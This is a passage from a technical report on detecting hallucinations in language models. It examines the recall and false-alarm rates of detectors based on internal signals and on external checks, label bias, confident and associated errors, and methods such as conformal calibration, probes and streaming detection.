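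| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Training a detector on one RAGTruth task and testing it on another gave similar results, with AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.65. In *PARALLAX*, DRIFT had an AUROC of only 0.31 on HaluBench after training on RAGTruth, so it tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones. It transferred better from HaluEval to HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.73.

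Small changes in wording can also make these detectors fail. Dubanowska and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Levinstein and Herrmann in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when the test sentences contained negations.

A label-free detector can end up measuring the task rather than hallucination, even though it has no labels from which to learn a link between the two. If the data mixes JSON prompts with ordinary text, for example, differences in format could easily dominate the directions that HaloScope uses.

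### Labels that depend on length

The labels used to test a detector can also be misleading. Many studies of question answering label answers using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. The fraction of each answer's words that belong to this sequence determines a score between 0 and 1. A common rule labels any answer scoring below 0.3 as a hallucination.

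Suppose the reference is "Riyadh" and the model writes "The capital of Saudi Arabia is the city of Riyadh". The answer contains the reference's only word, but its nine other words lower the score to 0.18, so the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination. With a one-word reference, the rule rejects every answer of six words or more.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak and colleagues (2025) re-tested several label-free detectors against GPT-4o-mini's judgements of whether each answer was correct in meaning. The table shows AUROC on NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google.

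| Detector | Mistral 7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral 7B, LLM judge | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE-L | Llama 3.1 8B, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |

With Mistral, perplexity went from a fairly good detector to a poor one when an LLM judge graded the answers. Janiak and colleagues report a drop of 45.9%, but they divide by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. The effect varies between models and datasets. On TriviaQA with Llama, scores rose under the LLM judge, from 0.733 to 0.789 for perplexity and from 0.769 to 0.832 for semantic entropy.

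To find out which labels were better, three people assessed 200 of Mistral's answers. They judged 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the LLM judge labelled as hallucinations. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers. Janiak and colleagues deliberately included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so the error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower. Even so, the LLM judge is an imperfect standard, and OpenHalDet uses the same judge model.

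ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so a detector that responds to length will look better than it is. EigenScore appears to be such a detector, as its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

Length also gave some indication of errors when the LLM judge supplied the labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. In a test where the prompt included example answers, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.747 and 0.694 for EigenScore. A detector that relies on length will flag long correct answers, so a user who wants detailed answers would see more false alarms.

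Length is visible in the output, so this result also leaves open how much hidden states add to what the output already shows. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from the output into one strong baseline. Adding hidden states raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. A probe on hidden states can therefore have a high AUROC by itself and still add little to a detector that uses the output well.

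### Recall and false alarms in tests of language models

These re-tests rarely give the figures a user would need. *PARALLAX*, OpenHalDet and *The Illusion of Progress* all rely on AUROC or similar measures that average over thresholds, and Liu and colleagues do the same for their geometric scores. None of the four gives a false positive rate at a stated recall. *HalluScan* adds precision and recall, but at the threshold that best balances them on a validation set. *Features as Rewards* (2026) defines a more practical measure for a hallucination probe, the average number of false detections per generated text.

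Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D²HScore*, do report such figures for a label-free detector. D²HScore flags an answer if its hidden states differ little from token to token and change little from layer to layer. They give the false positive rate at 95% recall, but they seem to treat correct answers as the positive class, because the precision–recall scores are much higher for strong models than for weak ones. If so, a published value of 80% means that the detector misses 80% of hallucinations when it passes 95% of correct answers. With hallucinations as the positive class, as in this report, that is 20% recall at a false positive rate of 5%.

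The table converts these figures and adds two other detectors. The ReDeEP rates are calculated from the precision and recall Dubanowska and colleagues published. The last detector comes from *The Detectability Gap* (2026) and works on a diffusion language model, which fills in an answer over many steps instead of writing it from left to right.

| Detector | Trained on labels | Test | Recall | False positive rate |
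|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | median of 20 model–dataset pairs | 9% | 5% |
| D²HScore | no | median of the same 20 pairs | 19% | 5% |
| D²HScore | no | worst pair | 4% | 5% |
| D²HScore | no | best pair | 93% | 5% |
| ReDeEP | no, but tuned | RAGTruth, all tasks | 68% | 26% |
| ReDeEP | no, but tuned | RAGTruth, structured data | 75% | 89% |
| ReDeEP | no, but tuned | RAGTruth, question answering | 46% | 30% |
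| ReDeEP | no, but tuned | RAGTruth, summaries | 29% | 16% |
| Diffusion-model detector | yes | TriviaQA | 66% | at most 30% |
| Diffusion-model detector | yes | HotpotQA | 69% | at most 30% |
| Diffusion-model detector | yes | PopQA | 88% | at most 30% |

Flagging 5% of answers at random would catch 5% of hallucinations, so perplexity, which catches 9%, is barely useful at that threshold. D²HScore typically catches about twice as many as perplexity but still misses four out of five. If hallucinations were instead the positive class, D²HScore's median false positive rate at 95% recall would be about 81%, which is no more encouraging.

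ReDeEP's overall result again doesn't show the large differences between tasks. On structured data, it flagged a larger share of the correct answers (24 of 27) than of the hallucinations.

D²HScore's best result was with a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a reading-comprehension test called Belebele. Perplexity also caught 77% of hallucinations there, so they were probably easy to detect. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens. A reasoning model can reach that limit before it gives an answer, and their exact-match rule would label the unfinished output a hallucination. Such outputs may be easy to recognise, but a simple check for a missing answer would also catch them.

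The median result is closer to what a user could expect. If 30% of answers were hallucinations, about 62% of the answers D²HScore flagged would be hallucinations, but it would miss 81% of all hallucinations.

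## Why correct answers and hallucinations look alike inside the model

Flawed datasets and labels explain only some of the poor results in these re-tests. Some hallucinations also lack the internal signs that detectors rely on, and some correct outputs have them.

### Hallucinations that come from real associations

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu but built his career in Chicago, so an LLM has probably learned a strong link between him and Chicago. That link could lead it to write correctly that he taught law in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that the model recalls "Chicago" in much the same way in both cases. They call the error an associated hallucination. An unassociated hallucination has no such link. For example, a model that has learned nothing about someone named Brenda Johnston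 may write that she was born in Portland.

They tested this with Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts, each asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

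This sorting guarantees that associated hallucinations depend heavily on attention to the name. Cheang and colleagues therefore also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, one layer at a time. Both changes affected associated hallucinations about as strongly as correct answers, and affected unassociated hallucinations much less.

The hidden states at the last token showed the same division. At layer 25 of Llama, their average cosine similarity between prompts was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Unassociated hallucinations are probably more alike because little information about the person reaches the last token, so its hidden state mostly reflects wording that many prompts share.

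The table shows how well several signals separated each kind of hallucination from correct answers, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Trained on labels | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | no | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement of five sampled answers | no | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Attention to the name | yes | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
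| Hidden state of the name | yes | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hidden state of the last token | yes | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

The best probe on Llama caught 90% of unassociated hallucinations at a false positive rate of 17%, but only 70% of associated ones at a false positive rate of 42%. For associated hallucinations, the normal model used earlier predicts a false positive rate of 43% at 70% recall and about 72% at 90% recall.

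Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true. However, their evidence covers only four facts about people and two fairly small models. An AUROC of 0.69 is above chance, so the hidden states did contain some information about these errors. The associated group may also include guesses, since a model still relies on the name when it infers a country from an unfamiliar name and then picks a typical father's name from that country.

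*When the Wrong Key Wins* found a similar overlap on questions that ask a model to choose between two people. It measured how much more often a keyword from the question, such as an award, came up when the model described one candidate than when it described the other. The difference averaged 34 percentage points for questions the model answered wrongly and 32 for those it answered correctly, so a strong association does not by itself indicate an error.

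Associated hallucinations are more common for well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 1% of answers were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 14% and 34%, so associated hallucinations made up 29% of the errors. A user who asks mainly about famous people would see fewer errors, but a larger share of them would be hard to detect.

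### Errors made with high certainty

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted errors by how certain the model was. They sampled 15 more answers to each question the model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. The table shows AUROC for Llama-3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Detector | Trained on labels | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
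|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | no | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on hidden states | yes | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy is expected, because the score is zero whenever all the sampled answers agree. A threshold low enough to flag errors that the model repeats in every sample would also flag every correct answer.

Larger models may not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models of different sizes and found that errors that vary between repeated answers became much rarer as size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If that trend continues, uncertainty scores will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

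A model may be certain of a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all of six attempts and asked them again after a short introduction, such as a child asking for help with a school project. The model then got some of them wrong. For each measure of certainty, they chose the threshold that best separated these errors from correct answers, and 10% to 40% of the errors still counted as certain. Mistral-7B Instruct, for example, named J.K. Rowling as the publisher of one of her own books with a probability of 0.99.

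On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B Instruct's high-certainty errors under two different introductions overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% expected by chance, so these errors were not random.

The 10% to 40% figure applies only to errors on questions that the model had already answered correctly, so the share among all hallucinations could be quite different. The figure may also be too high, because two of the six example errors that Simhi and colleagues list are arguably correct answers. "Species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area, and Molly Parker did play the mother in the 2018 version of *Lost in Space*.

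Some detectors are not meant to catch confident errors. *D-Score* (2026) describes a detector, based on hidden states, that is designed to find unsupported claims the model represents as unlikely to be true. That is a reasonable goal, but a detector could score well on it and still miss unsupported claims that the model represents as true.

### Correct outputs that look suspicious

In the opposite case, a correct output produces the internal signals typical of a hallucination. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed error analysis. It divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 words and short phrases and labels 15% of them as hallucinated. The token probabilities come from Llama-3 8B reading the biographies, not from ChatGPT writing them.

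At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, token probability caught 74% of the hallucinated phrases with a precision of 18%, which implies a false positive rate of about 60%. Entropy caught 86% at a false positive rate of about 74%. Both were only slightly better than flagging phrases at random.

Many of the false alarms followed a pattern:

- **First words of sentences.** Token probability raised the most false alarms on the first six words of a sentence, where only 9% of words were hallucinated. It missed more hallucinations towards the end, where the rate was 36%. Spilled energy also gave false alarms on first words.
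- **Names.** Focus, the most accurate of the five scores tested, flagged "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale" in accurate statements. It looks mainly at names and other keywords, which is sensible because about 31% of proper nouns were hallucinated. But that means about 69% were correct.

Evidence for other kinds of output is thinner, and some of it comes from detectors that do not use internal signals:

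- **Known facts in an unusual setting.** In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, many correct answers had low certainty, even though the model had answered the same questions correctly every time before.
- **Free translation.** *Fact over Fiction* found that its trained detector often flagged synonyms, such as "said" for "stated". It also flagged words that English grammar requires but colloquial Sinhala leaves out. These observations come from inspecting examples, not from a count. A detector that measures the source's contribution could plausibly flag the same added words, because they have no counterpart in the source.
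- **Numbers.** *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) describes a detector that matches text patterns. Six of its seven false alarms in one category were correct amounts in a format such as "$5 million". An internal detector would not share that flaw, but uncertainty about how to write a number could still raise its score.
- **Rare facts.** Correct answers about obscure people probably resemble unassociated hallucinations, because the model has only a weak representation of the person. Cheang and colleagues don't report false positives by popularity, so this is untested.
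- **Hedged answers.** The finding by Kim, Gal and colleagues that detectors flag open uncertainty more often than confident errors suggests that "I think it's Riyadh, but I'm not sure" would score as suspicious. The answer is nevertheless correct.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering those it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had previously led to unassociated hallucinations, 28% of those that had led to associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training therefore did not teach the model to distinguish associated hallucinations from correct answers.

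### Why 90% recall brings so many false alarms

The earlier comparison of two detectors with the same AUROC showed that reaching 90% recall can produce many false alarms when some hallucinations leave no internal trace. Suppose a model produces 100 hallucinations and 900 correct outputs. The detector scores 70 of the hallucinations above every correct output, and the other 30 have the same score distribution as the correct outputs. It can catch the 70 without a false alarm, but 90% recall requires catching 20 of the other 30. A threshold that catches two-thirds of those 30 also flags two-thirds of the correct outputs, which produces 600 false alarms and a false positive rate of 67%.

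Catching the last 20 hallucinations thus costs 30 false alarms each. In general, if a share *e* of hallucinations is easy to detect and the rest look exactly like correct outputs, the false positive rate at 90% recall is

FPR = (0.9 − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

for any *e* up to 0.9. It is 80% when half of the hallucinations are easy, 50% when 80% are, and zero when 90% are. Making the easy cases even easier doesn't help, because the detector already catches all of them.

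Some correct outputs also carry the trace, which adds to the problem. Suppose 90 of the 900 correct outputs have the same scores as the 70 clear hallucinations, and the 30 hidden hallucinations have the same scores as the other 810 correct outputs.

| Hallucinations caught | False alarms with the trace | False alarms without the trace | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 90 | 0 | 10% | 44% |
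| 90 of 100 | 90 | 540 | 70% | 13% |

At 70% recall, every false alarm is a correct output that looks suspicious. Reaching 90% recall means also catching hallucinations that look normal, which causes most of the false alarms at that level.

Real groups overlap less neatly. The next table estimates the false positive rate at 90% recall for different mixtures of errors, using the normal model and the AUROCs that Cheang and colleagues measured for Llama. The 16% is the share of associated hallucinations in their whole dataset, and the 29% is the share among the best-known people.

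| Signal | No associated errors | 16% associated | 29% associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, no labels | 40% | 59% | 71% |
| Probe on the last token, with labels | 21% | 34% | 45% |

The estimates for the probe are probably too low because they assume that one probe could match two probes trained separately on the two kinds of error. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture, the AUROC was about 0.8, down from about 0.9 on unassociated hallucinations alone.

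### Missing information, or information that is hard to find

Two explanations fit these results. The model's internal signals may contain no information that separates certain hallucinations from correct outputs, in which case no internal detector can distinguish them. Or the information may be there, but in a form that current label-free methods miss.

Supervised probes outperformed label-free detectors on HaluBench, which gives the second explanation some support. The gap is also large for self-consistent errors. Across the four models and two datasets Tan and colleagues tested, probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. Probes may partly learn which topics are difficult, but they still reached 0.69 to 0.79 when trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

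Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that LLMs encode truthfulness in two ways. They trained probes on 12 models and then blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question. Some of the probes' predictions changed, so these had depended on the link between question and answer. Others stayed the same and seemed to depend on the answer alone. The first kind was more common for popular subjects and the second for obscure ones. Using this distinction improved hallucination detection by up to 10%.

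Luo and colleagues also took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. Many of the probes' classifications changed, as they should if the probes respond to errors. But the original answer usually has no connection to a randomly chosen subject, so the resulting error resembles an unassociated hallucination. The test therefore shows little about whether a probe can detect a wrong answer that is associated with the subject, such as Chicago for Obama's birthplace.

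The information may also become available only when the model does more computation. *When the Wrong Key Wins* removes the most influential keyword from a question and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes. If the original answer was wrong, the preference often shifts to the correct candidate, whereas if it was correct, the model tends to end up with no clear preference. This method gave an AUROC of 0.910 on questions for which the model had the necessary knowledge. It is unclear how well the method would work on open questions, which don't come with a second candidate.

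Asking the model to reason about a statement can also help. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could identify sentences containing misinformation. Reasoning step by step raised recall from 21.9% to 58.2%, while the false positive rate, calculated from the published precision, rose from about 4% to 11%. Under the normal model, this is a real improvement, equivalent to raising the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the false sentences on request, by changing one detail in a true sentence, and it might find its natural errors harder to recognise.

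Hallucinations may also leave a trace in how groups of features coordinate, which most detectors don't measure. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers to factual questions still involved the model's retrieval features, but that groups of these features were less closely coordinated than in correct answers. A probe on one layer's hidden state could miss this pattern.

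The two explanations probably apply to different errors. Much of the information about self-consistent errors seems to be present inside the model, since probes find it. The evidence for this is weaker for associated hallucinations, where detection reached an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.69 even with labelled examples.

An experiment on matched pairs could help show whether the model's internal states lack the information that separates correct answers from associated hallucinations, or whether label-free methods fail to find it. Researchers would pair correct answers with associated hallucinations about the same people, with similar confidence and wording. They would then train probes on more and more labelled pairs and test them on new people and new kinds of fact. If the AUROC kept rising towards the 0.93 that Cheang and colleagues found for unassociated hallucinations, the information would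 be present and the label-free methods would be missing it. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5 at every layer, even for more flexible probes, the information would probably be absent, although the probes could have missed it.

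## Ways to lower false alarms, and what each costs

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. Under the normal model used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.87 catches 90% of hallucinations at a false positive rate (FPR) of 38%, 62% at an FPR of 10%, 48% at 5% and 23% at 1%. A better score can lower the FPR without lowering recall, but it usually requires labels, a second model or more computation.

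### Setting a threshold with a few correct outputs

A builder can set the FPR with a percentile of the scores of correct outputs, as described earlier, but that percentile is hard to estimate from only a few outputs. Conformal p-values deal with this by counting ranks. The builder scores *n* correct outputs, called the calibration set, and gives a new output with score *s* the value

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least *s*) / (1 + *n*)

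The detector flags the output if *p* is at most *α*, the FPR that the builder is willing to accept.

Suppose nine correct calibration answers have scores of 0.1, 0.2, up to 0.9, and a new answer scores 0.85. Counting the new answer, two of the ten scores are at least that high, so *p* is 2/10 and a detector with *α* = 0.2 flags the answer. A correct new answer from the same source as the other nine is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has a 20% chance of landing in the top two and causing a false alarm, whatever the distribution of scores. But with nine calibration answers *p* can't be below 0.1, so a detector needs at least 19 for an FPR of 5% and at least 99 for 1%.

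The 20% is an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have drawn. For a 10% target, the actual FPR has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration answers and about 1 point with 1,000.

The method needs no examples of hallucinations, but someone has to confirm that the calibration outputs are correct, and new outputs must resemble the calibration outputs. If a builder calibrates on questions about famous people and users ask about obscure ones, correct answers may score higher and the FPR may exceed the target without warning. The method also does not guarantee good recall. A random score would meet a 10% FPR target but catch only 10% of hallucinations.

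### Combining scores under a limit on false alarms

P-values put all scores on the same scale, so a builder can use them to combine detectors. Flagging an output whenever any score has a *p* of at most 10% would cause too many false alarms, at a rate of up to 34% with four independent scores. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025), a study of unusual images, describes several classic remedies. Bonferroni's rule divides the limit by the number of scores, so at least one of the four would need a *p* of at most 2.5%. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values, so several moderately low values can be enough to flag the output.

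Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, adapt a rule that also works when the scores are correlated. They sort the *K* p-values from lowest to highest and flag the output if, for any *j*,

*j*-th lowest *p* ≤ *α* / ((1 + *ε*)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)) × *j*/*K*

Here *ε* is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, a target of 10% and no margin, the limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. An output with p-values of 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.5% and 40% is flagged because the third value is below 3.6%. Bonferroni's rule would not flag it.

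A theorem guarantees that the FPR stays at or below *α*, except for a chosen probability *δ* of drawing an unlucky calibration set. For four scores, a 10% target, *ε* = 0.5 and *δ* = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 4,000 correct prompts for calibration. A larger *ε* reduces that number but tightens the limits, which lowers recall. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli had only 2,500 to 3,700 correct prompts per dataset, and they acknowledge that the 1,000 they used for calibration are too few for a strong guarantee.

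The experiments instead used limits adjusted to give an FPR of 10%. The guaranteed limits would probably be stricter and catch fewer hallucinations. The table shows recall at an FPR of 10% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and on TriviaQA. All four single scores, including semantic entropy, are computed by comparing 20 sampled answers, without using hidden states.

| Model | CoQA: worst single score | CoQA: best single score | CoQA: combined | TriviaQA: worst single score | TriviaQA: best single score | TriviaQA: combined |
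|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 57% | 71% | 71% | 30% | 85% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 61% | 57% | 45% | 85% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 68% | 65% | 57% | 87% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 55% | 73% | 68% | 45% | 90% | 91% |

The combination never beats the best single score by more than 1.4 points, and on CoQA it is slightly worse with every model. It mainly protects against choosing a bad score. Lexical similarity, which measures how many words the sampled answers share, was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for all four on TriviaQA. A builder without labelled hallucinations couldn't have known this in advance.

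These recall figures are probably higher than a user would see when judging one answer at a time. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli counted a prompt as correct only if at least 18 of its 20 answers matched the reference under ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure. A prompt with 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones therefore counted as a hallucination, and scores that measure disagreement detect such prompts easily.

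They also tried calibrating on a mix of 3,000 correct prompts from both datasets. Recall rose by up to 2.5 points in seven of the eight cases and fell by 3.6 points in the other. Because they adjusted the limits to keep the FPR at 10%, these results don't show whether a threshold set on one dataset would keep its FPR on another.

Even with the FPR held at 10%, precision would be only about 7% at 70% recall and a 1% base rate.

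### Combining internal and external detectors

Different detectors miss different hallucinations, so combining them can improve the score itself. Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) propose a method called STARE in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*. STARE rescales each detector's score to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores in a reference set of translations. It then multiplies each original score by its rescaled value and adds up the results. If a detector's scores already run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.9 contributes 0.81 and a score of 0.3 contributes 0.09, so higher scores get more weight. The reference translations need no labels, and about 1,000 are enough.

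The table shows results on the German–English dataset and on ten translation directions from *HalOmi*. FPR is at 90% recall.

| Detector | German–English: AUROC | German–English: FPR | *HalOmi*: AUROC | *HalOmi*: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single internal detector | 0.870 | 48.4% | 0.867 | 28.9% |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.917 | 26.9% | 0.888 | 35.0% |
| Internal detectors combined | 0.891 | 42.5% | 0.899 | 30.4% |
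| External detectors combined | 0.933 | 20.7% | 0.898 | 32.7% |
| All combined | 0.941 | 17.1% | 0.912 | 28.9% |

On German–English, the full combination would raise about 530 false alarms, against about 840 for LaBSE alone. The external model CometKiwi is good at detecting repeated phrases, while LaBSE is better at detecting detached translations, so more hallucinations get a clearly abnormal score from at least one detector.

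On *HalOmi*, combining all seven detectors gave an FPR of 28.85% at 90% recall, almost the same as the 28.86% for average token log-probability (Seq-Logprob) alone. Himmi and colleagues report about a six-point improvement because they compare the combination with LaBSE, the single detector with the highest AUROC. Combining only the internal detectors improved the AUROC but raised the FPR by 1.5 points over Seq-Logprob.

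The FPR also depends on how the detectors' scores are combined. When Himmi and colleagues used the highest rescaled score instead of the sum, the combined internal detectors had an FPR of 63% on German–English, worse than the best of them alone. Under that rule, one noisy detector can set off an alarm by itself. Dropping two detectors from the full combination could lower the FPR from 17.1% to 13.7%, but Himmi and colleagues needed labelled hallucinations to identify which two.

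Combining internal detectors takes little extra computation. The larger gains on German–English came from running external models on every translation, which gives up the main practical advantage of internal detection.

### Training a probe on labels

Labelled examples can help a detector make better use of signals the model already computes. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes probes that score each token as the model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label the names, dates, citations and similar details in the training texts. A linear probe learned to predict these labels from the hidden state of a late layer. A second version also trained LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights that can make the hidden states more informative but may change what the model writes.

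The table shows recall at an FPR of 10% for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact contains prompts for long factual texts, and HealthBench contains medical prompts that were not part of the training data.

| Detector | Trained on labels | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | no | 30% | 24% | 50% |
| Token entropy | no | 30% | 24% | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | no | 39% | 26% | 55% |
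| Linear probe | yes | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with LoRA | yes | 72% | 71% | 95% |

Labels roughly doubled recall on long texts at the same false positive rate, but they helped less consistently on short answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, for example, token entropy caught 86% of wrong TriviaQA answers, while the linear probe caught only 76%.

The label errors mentioned earlier make these figures uncertain. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as hallucinated. If 30% of details were really hallucinated and the same error rates applied, a detector that judged every detail correctly would appear to have 69% recall at an FPR of 9%. The LoRA probe has similar figures, with 72% recall at an FPR of 10%. Some of its apparent false alarms may therefore be real hallucinations that the labelling system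 missed.

Builders can reuse labels across models, since probes tested on text by a different model typically scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower in AUROC. But labels on short answers were a poor substitute for labels on long texts, because training only on short answers lowered AUROC by about 0.10.

The paper also tested a system that stops and declines to answer as soon as a token's score is too high. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Making its answers meaningfully more reliable also removed about half of the correct ones.

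Long texts also give a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. *Features as Rewards* reports 88% precision and 61% recall for its probes on text as Gemma-3-12B wrote it. In the paper's data, a text had about 64 checkable claims: 42 supported, 15 unsupported and the rest unclear. These figures imply about ten flags per text, including roughly one false alarm, and an FPR of about 3% per claim. If false alarms were independent, a text with 42 correct claims and no errors would have a 72% chance of at least one. Marking individual claims could be useful at that rate, but withholding every flagged text would block most texts without errors.

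### Checking with an external model

An external checker can use evidence that the generating model's signals may not reflect. In the peer-review test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 had a recall of 85% at an FPR of 0.3%, while a Qwen3-32B trained on artificial errors had a recall of 100% at an FPR of 22.1%. The test included only 20 real hallucinations, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude's recall is wide, from 62% to 97%. Claude's FPR is more certain, with an upper limit of about 0.8%.

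Other capable models did much worse on the artificial errors. When GPT-5.2 judged whole reviews, it caught 89% of those with an inserted error but also flagged about 73% of the sound ones, based on Lin and colleagues' published precision and recall. When it judged single sentences, it caught 73% of the errors and flagged about 16% of the sound sentences. A long review contains many legitimate criticisms that the checker can mistake for errors, so splitting the text may reduce false alarms, though it requires more checks.

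The trained Qwen3-32B shows that a low FPR in testing may not hold in real use. On artificial errors from the conference it was trained on, it flagged only about 4% of sound reviews. A version trained on another conference's reviews flagged 22% of sound reviews in the test on real errors. The change of conference may explain part of the increase. The sound reviews in the artificial test were probably also easier, because Lin and colleagues selected reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper.

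### False alarms while the model is writing

If users see text as the model generates it, a detector has to flag an error before they read it. Waiting for more tokens gives the detector more evidence, which reduces false alarms, but users see more of the hallucination before the detector flags it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measures this trade-off on RAGTruth, a dataset in which annotators marked the hallucinated words.

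In these texts, 0.4% of supported tokens were followed by a hallucinated one, compared with 90.7% of hallucinated tokens, so the average hallucinated passage lasted about 11 tokens. These rates imply that about 4.5% of all tokens were hallucinated.

The classic method for detecting such a change is CUSUM, which keeps a running total of evidence. Each token adds the logarithm of how much more likely its features are in hallucinated text than in supported text. The total resets to zero whenever it falls below zero, so a long stretch of normal text can't offset later evidence of a change. Suppose the alarm threshold is 3 and five tokens contribute −0.5, −0.5, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.5. The total is 0 after each of the first two tokens, then 1.2, 2.0 and 3.5, which triggers the alarm on the fifth token.

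In theory, the average delay is at least about ln *γ* / *D* tokens, where *γ* is the number of supported tokens per allowed false alarm and *D* is the average evidence each hallucinated token provides. Itkin estimates *D* at 3.5 for 33 features, which include token probabilities and the output of an external model that checks whether one text supports another. With one false alarm allowed per 100 supported tokens, the minimum average delay is then about 1.3 tokens.

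Real detectors were much slower. The table shows each detector's average delay, in tokens, for the hallucinations it caught, with the share it caught in brackets. All three learned from labelled tokens.

| Detector | One false alarm per 50 tokens | One per 100 tokens | One per 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one token at a time | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear, one token at a time | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
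| Recurrent network with running total | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |

The recurrent network reacted fastest but missed at least two-thirds of the hallucinations. Its recall rose as the false-alarm limit became stricter, probably because a false alarm before the hallucination begins uses up the detector's only alarm for that text. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens.

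One false alarm per 100 tokens is also a high rate for a whole answer. If alarms were independent, about 70% of correct 120-token answers would trigger at least one. Limiting false alarms to 1% of these answers would require a rate of about one per 12,000 tokens. In theory, this only doubles the minimum delay, to 2.7 tokens. But the recurrent network extracted only 0.78 units of evidence per token out of the 3.5 available, so the same formula gives it a delay of about 12 tokens. Its measured delays were longer than the formula predicts, so the average hallucinated passage would end before the alarm.

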